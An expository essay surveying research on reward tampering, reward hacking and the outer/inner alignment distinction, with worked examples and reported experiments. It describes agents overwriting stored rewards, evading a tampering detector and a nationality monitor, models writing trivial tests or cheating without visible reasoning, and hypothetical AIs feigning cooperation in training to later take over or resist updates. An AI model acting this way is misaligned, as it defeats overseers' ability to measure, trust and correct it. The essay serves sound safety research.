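Current-RF optimisation also doesn't stop the agent from taping pictures of diamonds to its camera, because the pictures leave the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining current-RF optimisation with Hibbard's proposal to base rewards on what the agent believes about the world. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

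They also consider agents that treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and learn about it from people. Such an agent can't change the fact, but its incentive to learn more might lead it to interrogate the user forcefully.

All these proposals change which policy is optimal, but they assume the agent chooses its actions according to the new objective. REINFORCE learns directly from the stored reward, so it would still make any tampering that succeeded more likely.

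### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change the training procedure. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor rates how good that action would be, including its long-term consequences, and training adjusts the action's probability based on the rating. Tampering may inflate the rating, but this raises the probability of whichever action the agent asked about.

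Suppose the office agent can sort mail, which the supervisor rates 0.9, or tamper, which she rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives at that step, and the agent currently tampers 20% of the time.

| Training uses ratings of | Average rating for sorting | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent took | 0.9 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 2.9 | 2 |

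With separate draws, sorting stays ahead by 0.9 however often the agent tampers. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average policy-gradient update if it adds the same amount to every rating. A version of decoupled approval based on Q-learning converges to the policy the supervisor most approves of.

They tested it in REALab, a simulated 3D environment where the agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change this feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10.

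| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
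| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered no more often than an agent with secure feedback, which had nothing to gain from tampering but still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. The results are averages of only two training runs, and the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from a person.

The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

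The main weakness of decoupled approval is that it assumes tampering affects all ratings equally. If the office agent could add 10 only to ratings of tampering, tampering would average 2 and sorting 0.9, so training would favour tampering. Permanently overwriting every rating with a 1 would instead leave no information in the ratings to learn from. The method also needs a supervisor who can foresee the consequences of each action.

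### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

A forecaster can lower its loss by influencing events, as when a newspaper's AI causes a bank run by predicting one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which is scored only when nobody sees its answer. A random process decides which answers to hide, and they call hiding an answer an "erasure".

Suppose the newspaper's software erases one answer in 100. In an ordinary episode, the editor asks for the chance of a run on the bank this week, and the oracle answers 10%. The software gives the oracle a reward of 0, shuts it down, and only then shows the editor the answer. Customers may read the forecast and panic, but nothing they do can affect the oracle's reward.

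In an erased episode, the oracle gets the same question and again answers 10%, but nobody sees the answer. At the end of the week, an automatic system checks whether there was a run and scores the forecast. The oracle's reward in either kind of episode is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise, $F$ is what happened, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The oracle doesn't know in advance which kind of episode it is in, so it should answer as though nobody will read it.

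If the chance of a run is 10% when there is no forecast, the expected log loss in an erased episode is 0.325 for a forecast of 10% and about 3.16 for a forecast of 97%, which was optimal when customers could read it. Erasure therefore changes the optimal forecast and removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a diagram in which the actual world has no path to the oracle's reward.

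The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when people could read the network's correct prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in episodes where the prediction was erased, but not in the others.

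This is an advantage for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the oracle's warnings to prevent the predicted events. It also describes a version in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so users still receive every answer.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the oracle learns only from erased episodes, and the automatic system must be able to check the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody saw the forecast. The users also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

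The design requires an automatic grader that the oracle can't manipulate. Nobody reads an erased answer, but a computer still processes it. An oracle that could hack this computer could record a perfect score, so if we count side channels and use the recorded loss, the optimal policy still tampers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of permitted answers, which would make it harder to hack the grader through the answer itself.

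One reply is that gradient descent wouldn't select for this hack. If the oracle learns the same way the digit classifier does, it doesn't learn anything from overwriting the recorded loss. An oracle that set its loss to zero might stop further updates, but so could any model that interfered with its training.

This is a good answer to the claim that training would reward the hack, but it leaves open what objective the trained oracle has. One oracle's objective might be to reduce the true difference between its answer and the label, while another's is to reduce the number that the grader records. If neither ever gets a chance to hack the grader in training, they behave identically and training can't select between them, so this is an inner alignment problem.

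Even an oracle whose goal is to reduce the true difference between its output and the label could do so by changing the label. To prevent this, designers would need an oracle whose goal is to match the label while ignoring its own influence on the label. That goal is unusual, and nothing in the erasure scheme guarantees that training will produce it.

### Scoring one step at a time

The sorting-office agent breaks in because later rewards make up for five steps without any. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the later rewards from each step's score. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

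$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

None of the five steps of the break-in earns an immediate reward. An overseer has no reason to approve of a step if she doesn't see how it helps to sort mail, even if she doesn't recognise it as part of a break-in. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not its later reward and approval. MONA therefore changes the optimal policy when a hack needs several steps.

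They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both exactly the same feedback at each step.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA got a lower recorded reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

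In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. When the researchers changed only the nationality, it described the same finances more negatively, and its score fell sharply. The MONA model's score barely changed.

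The third was a grid world in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole. An agent with a long planning horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The overseer's approval has to come from judging the plan in advance. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on results instead. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarded the summary if the decision was right. The model again learned to hint at nationality, this time in a way the frozen copy could pick up.

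MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, or try to mislead the overseer. The approval agents in REALab, which were as short-sighted as MONA agents, had the same limitation. They didn't go looking for the blocks that stored their feedback, but they tampered with any they met on the way to an apple.

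An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a mistake, so an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

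### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Another approach keeps the flawed score but limits how hard the agent can optimise it. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts with a trusted policy and ranks the plans that policy might produce by score. It then picks one at random from, say, the top 1% instead of taking the best. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If that policy would complete the sorting-office break-in once in $10^{15}$ attempts, the quantiliser would do so at most once in $10^{13}$.

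The tampering plan still has the highest score, but the quantiliser doesn't search for the highest score. Its drawbacks are that it can't do better than the best 1% of what the trusted policy already does and that it depends on that policy being trustworthy. OpenAI's o3 hacked its score in 0.7% of its runs on one set of software tasks. A quantiliser that used o3 as its trusted policy could hack in up to 70% of its runs.

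Developers of language models more often use a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and then the language model learns to score well on it. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the predicted rating, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the new model's choices depart from the original's. It is large if the new model often does things that the original would almost never do.

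*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail. It writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is "light-tailed" if its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and "heavy-tailed" if that probability shrinks more slowly.

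For example, suppose errors above $t$ have probability $1/t^2$ in a heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in a light-tailed case. A new model copies the original most of the time, but with probability $10/t$ it produces an output with an error above $t$. This raises its average reward by about 20 in the heavy-tailed case and about 10 in the light-tailed case.

| Error threshold $t$ | How often the new model exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy-tailed | KL divergence, light-tailed |
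|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the model can get the same extra reward with almost no penalty by making its hacks rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can rise without limit while the model's outputs are no more valuable than the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Rare hacks could still be dangerous if their effects last, since the sorting-office agent needs to break in only once.

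If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the optimal policy's outputs as valuable as we like. But Kwa and colleagues think errors probably aren't independent of true value in practice.

A quantiliser has much the same problem. Picking from the top 1% amounts to picking at random from all outputs above some score. Kwa and colleagues show that as this threshold rises, the average true value falls back to the original model's if the errors in the score have sufficiently heavy tails.

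The scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts mostly looked light-tailed, though one result was ambiguous. A search for texts with unusually high scores found some, but using the best of them 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. The penalty should therefore work reasonably well against errors in reward models like these.

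With tampering, the largest possible error depends on what values the computer can store. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but only if the agent can't bypass the limit.

### Writing a better loss

Designers could also try to write a score that is safe to optimise even though it is incomplete. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

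In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

Now suppose the robot can act at random. One policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans any other room, so its proxy reward and its true reward are both 0.5. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, for a proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the owner prefers the second, so even the proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms is hackable.

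Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy's action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This remains true even if we consider only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking does exist if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one straight line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition as a correction to the original one.

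Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only disagreement with the true reward involves a policy that training would never find. A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), compares the proxy's optimal policy with an existing reference policy. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if optimising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does.

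Some small errors fail even the looser kind of test. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that must pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to a starting state that it takes a long time to leave.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the start. Each trip takes 102 steps on average, and repeated trips earn an average true reward of 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the unpleasant state a reward of 1 because it leads somewhere good, repeated trips earn 0.21 per step, while staying in the unpleasant state earns 1 per step. The optimal policy for the mistaken reward therefore stays there forever, which gives the worst possible true reward. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning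 rewards from people's choices can produce this mistake, because people often choose things for what they lead to.

A better formula would fix Marklund's agent or the cleaning robot, because in both cases the computer correctly applies a formula that is wrong. Skalse's theorem compares two such formulas, both of which stay fixed while the agent acts. Skalse and colleagues say that tampering can be treated as a special case, with the recorded reward as the proxy and the intended reward as the true one. They add that a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state included all its effects. But an agent that overwrites the stored reward also overwrites any penalty in the formula, so the designer still needs something like current-RF optimisation for the penalty to deter the agent.

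### Changing what the model sees in training

Developers of language models often penalise hacks that a monitor detects, but this leaves the incentive for hacks that the monitor misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites evidence that training against a monitor can make a model either honest or better at evading the monitor. The REALab agent evaded its monitor by moving its blocks a little at a time.

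Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ask the model to misbehave during training and remove the request afterwards. For example, the training prompt might ask for code that passes the provided tests but fails on other inputs. A model that hacks the tests is then following instructions, so training does less to teach it to hack when nobody asks. In four settings, this reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of useful abilities. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it.

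In *Countdown-Code*, researchers told two small Qwen models during training that they could pass by rewriting the function that checked their answers. The models did so nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers left this out during testing, the hacking almost disappeared.

The method changes how the models behave under other prompts without changing the optimum of the training reward, which the models in this experiment came close to reaching. Its drawback is that the model hacks freely during training, which would be unacceptable if the hack involved breaking into a real company's servers.

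According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Mythos Preview still sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's tests, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how often it would have cheated without the technique.

Another method, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), labels training examples by how the model's work will be evaluated. It is meant to make a model trained under weak evaluation behave well when the label describes stronger evaluation. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

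It is also somewhat unclear why inoculation works. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites an analysis that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. The model may partly be learning to misbehave when the prompt contains a particular kind of sentence. The same paper cites a finding that sentences of a similar form can trigger the bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that several common interventions can hide misbehaviour behind contextual triggers. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary prompts might conclude that the problem was gone.

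## Should designers still aim for a loss function with a safe optimum?

Designers use counterfactual oracles and current-RF optimisation to try to make the optimal policy safe. When they use quantilisers or inoculation prompting, they leave a bad optimum in place and try to keep the model away from it. Researchers disagree about whether a safe optimum is worth the effort and whether it is necessary.

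### Goodhart's law as models improve

Hubinger knew when he proposed his test that practical systems never reach a perfect loss, but he had two reasons for caring about the optimum anyway. One was that losses tend to outlast the techniques for minimising them. For example, researchers still train networks to classify images, but they have replaced the plain network designs they once used. Work on finding a good loss is therefore less likely to become obsolete than work on how to minimise it.

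His main reason was Goodhart's law. A loss may work well for today's models but stop tracking what we want when a more capable model optimizes it harder. Researchers commonly distinguish four ways this can happen.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors | The best of 100 equally good classifiers scores about 96.7% on a test of 1,000 pictures, but its real accuracy is 95% |
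| Extremal | The score tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Letters sorted per hour is a good measure until the agent sorts so fast that it must be ignoring the addresses |
| Causal | The score and the goal usually go together, but changing the score doesn't change the goal | Empty trays usually mean that the mail is sorted, but hiding the mail also empties the trays |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the score | A model scores well in training so that its designers will deploy it |

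Hubinger thinks an aligned optimum almost entirely rules out extremal and causal failures, because low loss must still coincide with good behaviour at the extreme. Regressional and adversarial failures can't occur at the optimum either, but they can occur before training reaches it. For instance, a model might learn a goal that only resembles the intended one, or might behave well only to deceive its designers.

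The argument assumes that every optimal model is aligned, so it fails if some optimal policies tamper with the loss. Overwriting the stored loss is a clear example of causal Goodhart, because writing a low number doesn't make a classifier better at reading digits. It is also extremal Goodhart, because loss stops tracking accuracy exactly where the loss is lowest.

A defender could apply the argument only to a model's official output. Cross-entropy then has a safe optimum for the digit classifier, and we can expect a better classifier to label pictures more accurately. But this narrower argument doesn't cover what the model might do through side channels, and a more capable model will probably find more of them. It therefore falls short of what Hubinger wanted, which was protection that would last as capabilities grew. Side channels matter most in reinforcement learning, where a tampered reward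 can change the weights.

A model can be very close to a safe optimum and still be unsafe. The malign program in the universal prior example loses about 6.9 nats the first time it betrays the user. Over a million predictions, this adds only 0.0000069 nats to the average loss. Hubinger claims only that an aligned optimum makes Goodhart failures less likely, which seems reasonable for official outputs. A designer choosing between two formulas should still prefer the one with the better optimum.

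### Optima that designers can describe

Hubinger preferred imitative amplification partly because its optimum is a tree of people, and we can reason about how people behave. The optimum of approval-based amplification is harder to describe than it looks. The people in the tree consult models that are optimized to earn approval, so the optimum isn't simply the answer that a tree of people would like best.

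Designers could ask each person to write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is. In principle, this rewards the model for imitating people instead of winning their approval. Hubinger doubts that it would work, because seeing the model's answer might change how people judge closeness. He has a similar worry about debate, since a false claim can be easier to defend than a true one.

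Imitation has drawbacks too. Its optimum is exactly a tree of people only if the training data keeps growing, and Hubinger leaves the case of finite data to inner alignment. A commenter worried that people in the tree couldn't solve some tasks without searching for the answer that gets the most approval, which would bring back the problem imitation was supposed to avoid.

### Turner's case against robust grading

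In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues that designers don't need a loss with a safe optimum. He criticises a plan in which they write a loss that captures what they want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that loss. The plan requires robust grading, his term for scoring that stays accurate even when a very capable agent searches for ways to exploit it.

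Suppose designers want diamonds, so they build an agent that picks whichever plan a grader estimates will produce the most diamonds. If one plan would produce a thousand diamonds, and another would produce none but make the grader estimate a million, the agent picks the second. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader can be fooled in ways unrelated to what it was meant to grade, because there are so many possible plans and a superintelligent agent would be searching through them.

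He adds that nobody has found an objective that is safe to maximise even for apparently simple tasks, such as making diamonds or copying a strawberry and then doing nothing else. He thinks the difficulty comes from robust grading itself, because researchers have had no more success with these tasks than with human values. He acknowledges, though, that the failures might just mean that alignment is hard.

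Turner also argues that a penalty for tampering may not make the optimum safe, because the agent is penalized only while it tampers but receives the higher reward from then on.

Suppose the agent in the sorting office loses 1 point on each of the five steps it needs to break in. With a discount rate of 0.99, tampering is still worth about 90.2, compared with 90 for honest work. With a discount rate of 0.999, even a penalty of 19 points per step isn't enough to make honest work the better option. A large enough penalty would work at any fixed discount rate below 1, but only if the office could detect each step.

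Turner instead suggests treating a loss as a chisel, which doesn't need to look like the statue. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, a trainer might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats are useful because of what the dog learns from them, even though the trainer doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible.

Turner expects that an AI capable enough to exploit every flaw in its loss could also control its own training. It could stop further updates by setting its learning rate to zero, or choose its own updates by setting the loss. If so, the loss function's optimum is mostly irrelevant. He therefore thinks designers should concentrate on the early and middle parts of training, when they can still influence what the AI values.

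He discusses an example that tests how far he and Hubinger disagree. A person watches through one-way glass as an AI solves mazes, and rewards it whenever it reaches a gold coin. The AI could fool this person by putting a screen behind the glass, so tampering is an optimal policy. But if training produces an AI that cares about gold coins, it has no reason to put up the screen.

Turner wrote a reply on Hubinger's behalf, which Hubinger called a reasonable representation of his view. In the reply, Hubinger accepts that the reward doesn't strictly have to withstand trickery if training produces this AI. But he expects designers would need more reward data to rule out an AI that also wants silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception during training. So in practice he would still worry about tricks that fool the person watching.

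Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to activate his brain's reward circuits, even though those circuits helped form his loyalty to his friends. Trying to activate the reward circuits as much as possible can be disastrous. Turner cites a 1986 case report about a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an implanted electrode. She spent whole days doing so and neglected her family and her health.

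He estimates that the human example is only about one bit of evidence against the plan, enough to double the odds that it is the wrong approach. He also agrees that brains and AI systems may form values differently.

### Does this leave designers with less control?

A reviewer of Turner's essay agreed that a loss shapes a model without determining its goals, but thought this made alignment harder because training might then produce strange goals that nobody could have predicted.

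Turner recognises that predicting how training shapes a model is the main difficulty, and he doubts that anyone will have a precise theory of it in time. But he thinks designers who want a model to care only about its loss face the same difficulty, even if the loss has a safe optimum, because they also have to know which training would produce such a model. He says he has never seen a detailed account of how one would work inside.

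Another commenter argued that rewards still need to be fairly robust, because training keeps presenting the grader with new situations. For instance, an AI that was supposed to stay near a diamond might hide it from the evaluation system, and the reward should still depend on the diamond. Turner replied that the rewards the AI actually receives are what matter, not whether the reward function has a bad optimum somewhere.

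A designer who followed Turner's advice would still have to fix the reward that OpenAI gave an agent for copying a hidden software library, because the agent actually received it. The same designer could ignore a break-in that no agent would find until long after training had shaped its goals. This is a smaller task than finding a perfect loss, but designers must still predict which flaws a model will find during training, and that becomes harder as models get better at planning.

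Turner accepts some reasoning about what a reward favours. In chess, where a program can check who won, he would reward winning. He also thinks it is generally better to reward good behaviour than bad. Shah says the idea that training minimises loss is like Newtonian mechanics, while the idea that losses supply a series of small updates is like quantum mechanics. The first idea is easier to use, but one should remember that it is an approximation.

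### A quiz about pull requests

The terms "outer" and "inner" could still help diagnose what went wrong with a system, even if designers gave up on finding a perfect loss. Shah tested this by describing two failures to more than ten full-time alignment researchers and asking them to classify each.

In the first scenario, an AI writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each one, and if it is useful, they merge it into the program and the AI gets a reward. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to merge useless changes all day.

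The second scenario is the same, except that Shah explains what the AI was thinking. It noticed that it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into trusting it, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the first failure outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first with more detail. If the extra detail makes the failure clearly inner, the first scenario should at least seem ambiguous without it.

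Shah suspects that people say "outer" when a description focuses on training and "inner" when it focuses on the AI's thoughts. Most failures involve both, so this can't be a good way to sort them. A commenter suggested instead that an outer failure had seemed much more likely without the extra detail. Shah had considered this but doubted it was common. The researchers quickly changed their minds after further thought, so the quiz shows only that their first intuitions were confused.

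More careful definitions don't settle the matter, because each requires a choice that changes the answer. One option is to compare the objective designers used with the one they had in mind. But the objective in the quiz could be either how useful a programmer judges a pull request to be or the probability that a programmer merges it, much like the choice between the intended and the recorded reward. Another option is to ask whether the training feedback was good, but then someone has to define good feedback.

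| Choice | How it classifies the second scenario |
|---|---|
| The objective is a programmer's judgement of usefulness | Inner |
| The objective is the probability that a programmer merges the pull request | Outer |
| Feedback is good if it rewards good pull requests | Inner |
| Feedback is good only if it rewards good pull requests written for good reasons | Outer |

Some failures are easy to classify as outer or inner misalignment. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned points by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with the coin at the end still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere. Shah is happy to call the first outer and the second inner, but he doesn't think researchers should try to classify every failure this way.

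Shah would rather use the distinction between outer and inner alignment to structure a plan. Designers first decide what counts as good feedback and build a process that provides it. Then they look for new situations in which the AI would behave badly, and change its training or design to prevent this. Providing good feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and fixing behaviour in new situations to inner alignment. Even here, he would avoid the two terms and talk directly about things like the quality of feedback or what the model knows that its overseers don't. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* similarly recommends that designers decide explicitly what they expect the reward function and the training process each to handle.

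### Where does tampering belong?

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo offers several ways to draw the distinction. The simplest is to put a trained model in a new environment and score it with the original reward function. When the model competently does something undesirable, the failure is outer if the reward is high and inner if it is low.

The sorting-office agent doesn't fit either category, because after it breaks in, the computer records a reward of 1 at every step, while the original function would have given 0. This is why Ngo keeps "tampering failures" as a third category. The pull-request AI has the same problem, because each forced merge earns a reward that the programmers never meant to give.

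Ngo's next version classifies failures by their cause. A failure is outer if designers could have prevented it by correcting a few training rewards, and inner if the model would have misbehaved despite large changes to the rewards. OpenAI's library-copying agent then looks like an outer failure, since rewarding the copied answer was an identifiable mistake. The pull-request AI looks more like an inner failure, because all its training rewards were correct.

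The boundary between outer and inner failures could move as techniques improve. If designers learned to reward a model for what happens inside its network, failing to penalise deceptive thoughts would become an outer failure. Ngo sees this as an advantage because it would turn an obscure problem into one that designers know how to fix.

He also considers the goals a network represents internally, and systems that keep learning after deployment. For these systems, he suggests calling a failure "outer" if better feedback could have changed the system's goals before it caused a catastrophe. A commenter doubted that feedback would matter much by then, since an AI trying to avoid change could secretly cancel the updates.

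Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defends the original distinction between outer and inner failures for rewards that depend only on what an AI does, not on what it is thinking. He calls it an outer failure when the AI is rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and an inner failure when it is rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. He classifies both of Shah's scenarios as inner failures because the programmers never rewarded a bad pull request in training.

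This distinction helps designers choose a remedy. A better reward function could fix an outer failure. But if the existing reward already matches the designer's intentions, a different reward for the same behaviour wouldn't help, and designers would have to change something else, such as the training environment. The definition handles the quiz more cleanly than Shah's alternatives, but only because it specifies that good feedback concerns behaviour alone.

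A participant in a later discussion with Byrnes objected that the term "inner" covers too much. Many goals fit the same training rewards but lead to very different behaviour in new situations, and only some of them involve deception. Byrnes agreed, but still thought it was useful to know whether a reward had ever encouraged the wrong behaviour.

Tampering causes trouble for his approach too. Byrnes considers an AI that predicts how much reward each of its plans will earn, and that thinks of hacking the part of itself that computes reward. Learning to value this plan highly would make the AI's predictions more accurate, which in one sense would improve its inner alignment, but the designers don't want that. If the reward is open to tampering, better inner alignment can make the whole system worse, because an agent that perfectly pursues its recorded reward is the one most likely to tamper.

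Byrnes doesn't recommend the kind of training his defence applies to. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that rewards based only on behaviour will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something terrible. He thinks almost every reward function in the literature is of this kind. He doesn't find the two terms meaningful when a reward also depends on an AI's thoughts. Shah, however, thinks one could extend them by defining good feedback as rewarding the right action for the right reasons.

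In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes still included inner and outer alignment among the ideas he found indispensable. But he wrote in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that such distinctions had clarified the problem without producing a good solution. Unlike Turner, he wants researchers to work much more on finding better kinds of reward.

### What Hubinger means by outer alignment now

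Hubinger has also moved away from judging a loss by its optimum. In a passage Turner quotes, he says the "biggest mistake" in formulating the terms was to presume that designers would build an aligned model by finding an aligned loss and then a model that optimises it. There may be other ways to build one.

His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, defines outer and inner alignment without mentioning an optimal policy. It defines outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which is hard because people can't reliably check work they don't understand. Inner alignment is defined as ensuring that models generalise well and behave well for the right reasons.

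Hubinger thought existing models hadn't yet made oversight fundamentally difficult, because people could still understand what the models were doing. Alignment researcher Jan Leike also says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet.

But some misbehaviour may already be harder to detect than Hubinger suggested. One reason he gave for optimism was that misaligned models put their bad reasoning into their written thoughts. In AISI's later tests, Claude Opus 4.7 usually wrote no reasoning when it cheated. Reading a model's reasoning, one of the easier methods of oversight, is therefore unreliable, though people could still find the cheating by examining what the model did.

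Hubinger has become less worried about prediction since 2020, when he used the malign universal prior to argue against it. By 2025, he expected that training a model purely to predict would produce a predictor and not an agent, "even in the limit". He put the chance that such training would cause a catastrophic problem at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. These are estimates of what training will produce, so they don't refute the older argument about an ideal predictor, but they make it much less important in practice.

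Hubinger is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. In early 2024, he gave a 20–25% chance that enough of this training would select for misaligned agents with catastrophic results, and in 2025 he still considered it the most concerning possibility. For example, an AI that learns to run a business for profit gets more reward if it acquires resources and influence and avoids being shut down. This argument is still about which behaviour a reward favours, though it includes no formal test of the optimum. It is also consistent with the sorting-office calculation, in which tampering is worthwhile only if the agent looks far enough ahead. In 2025, Hubinger thought developers had done little such training but were clearly moving toward it.
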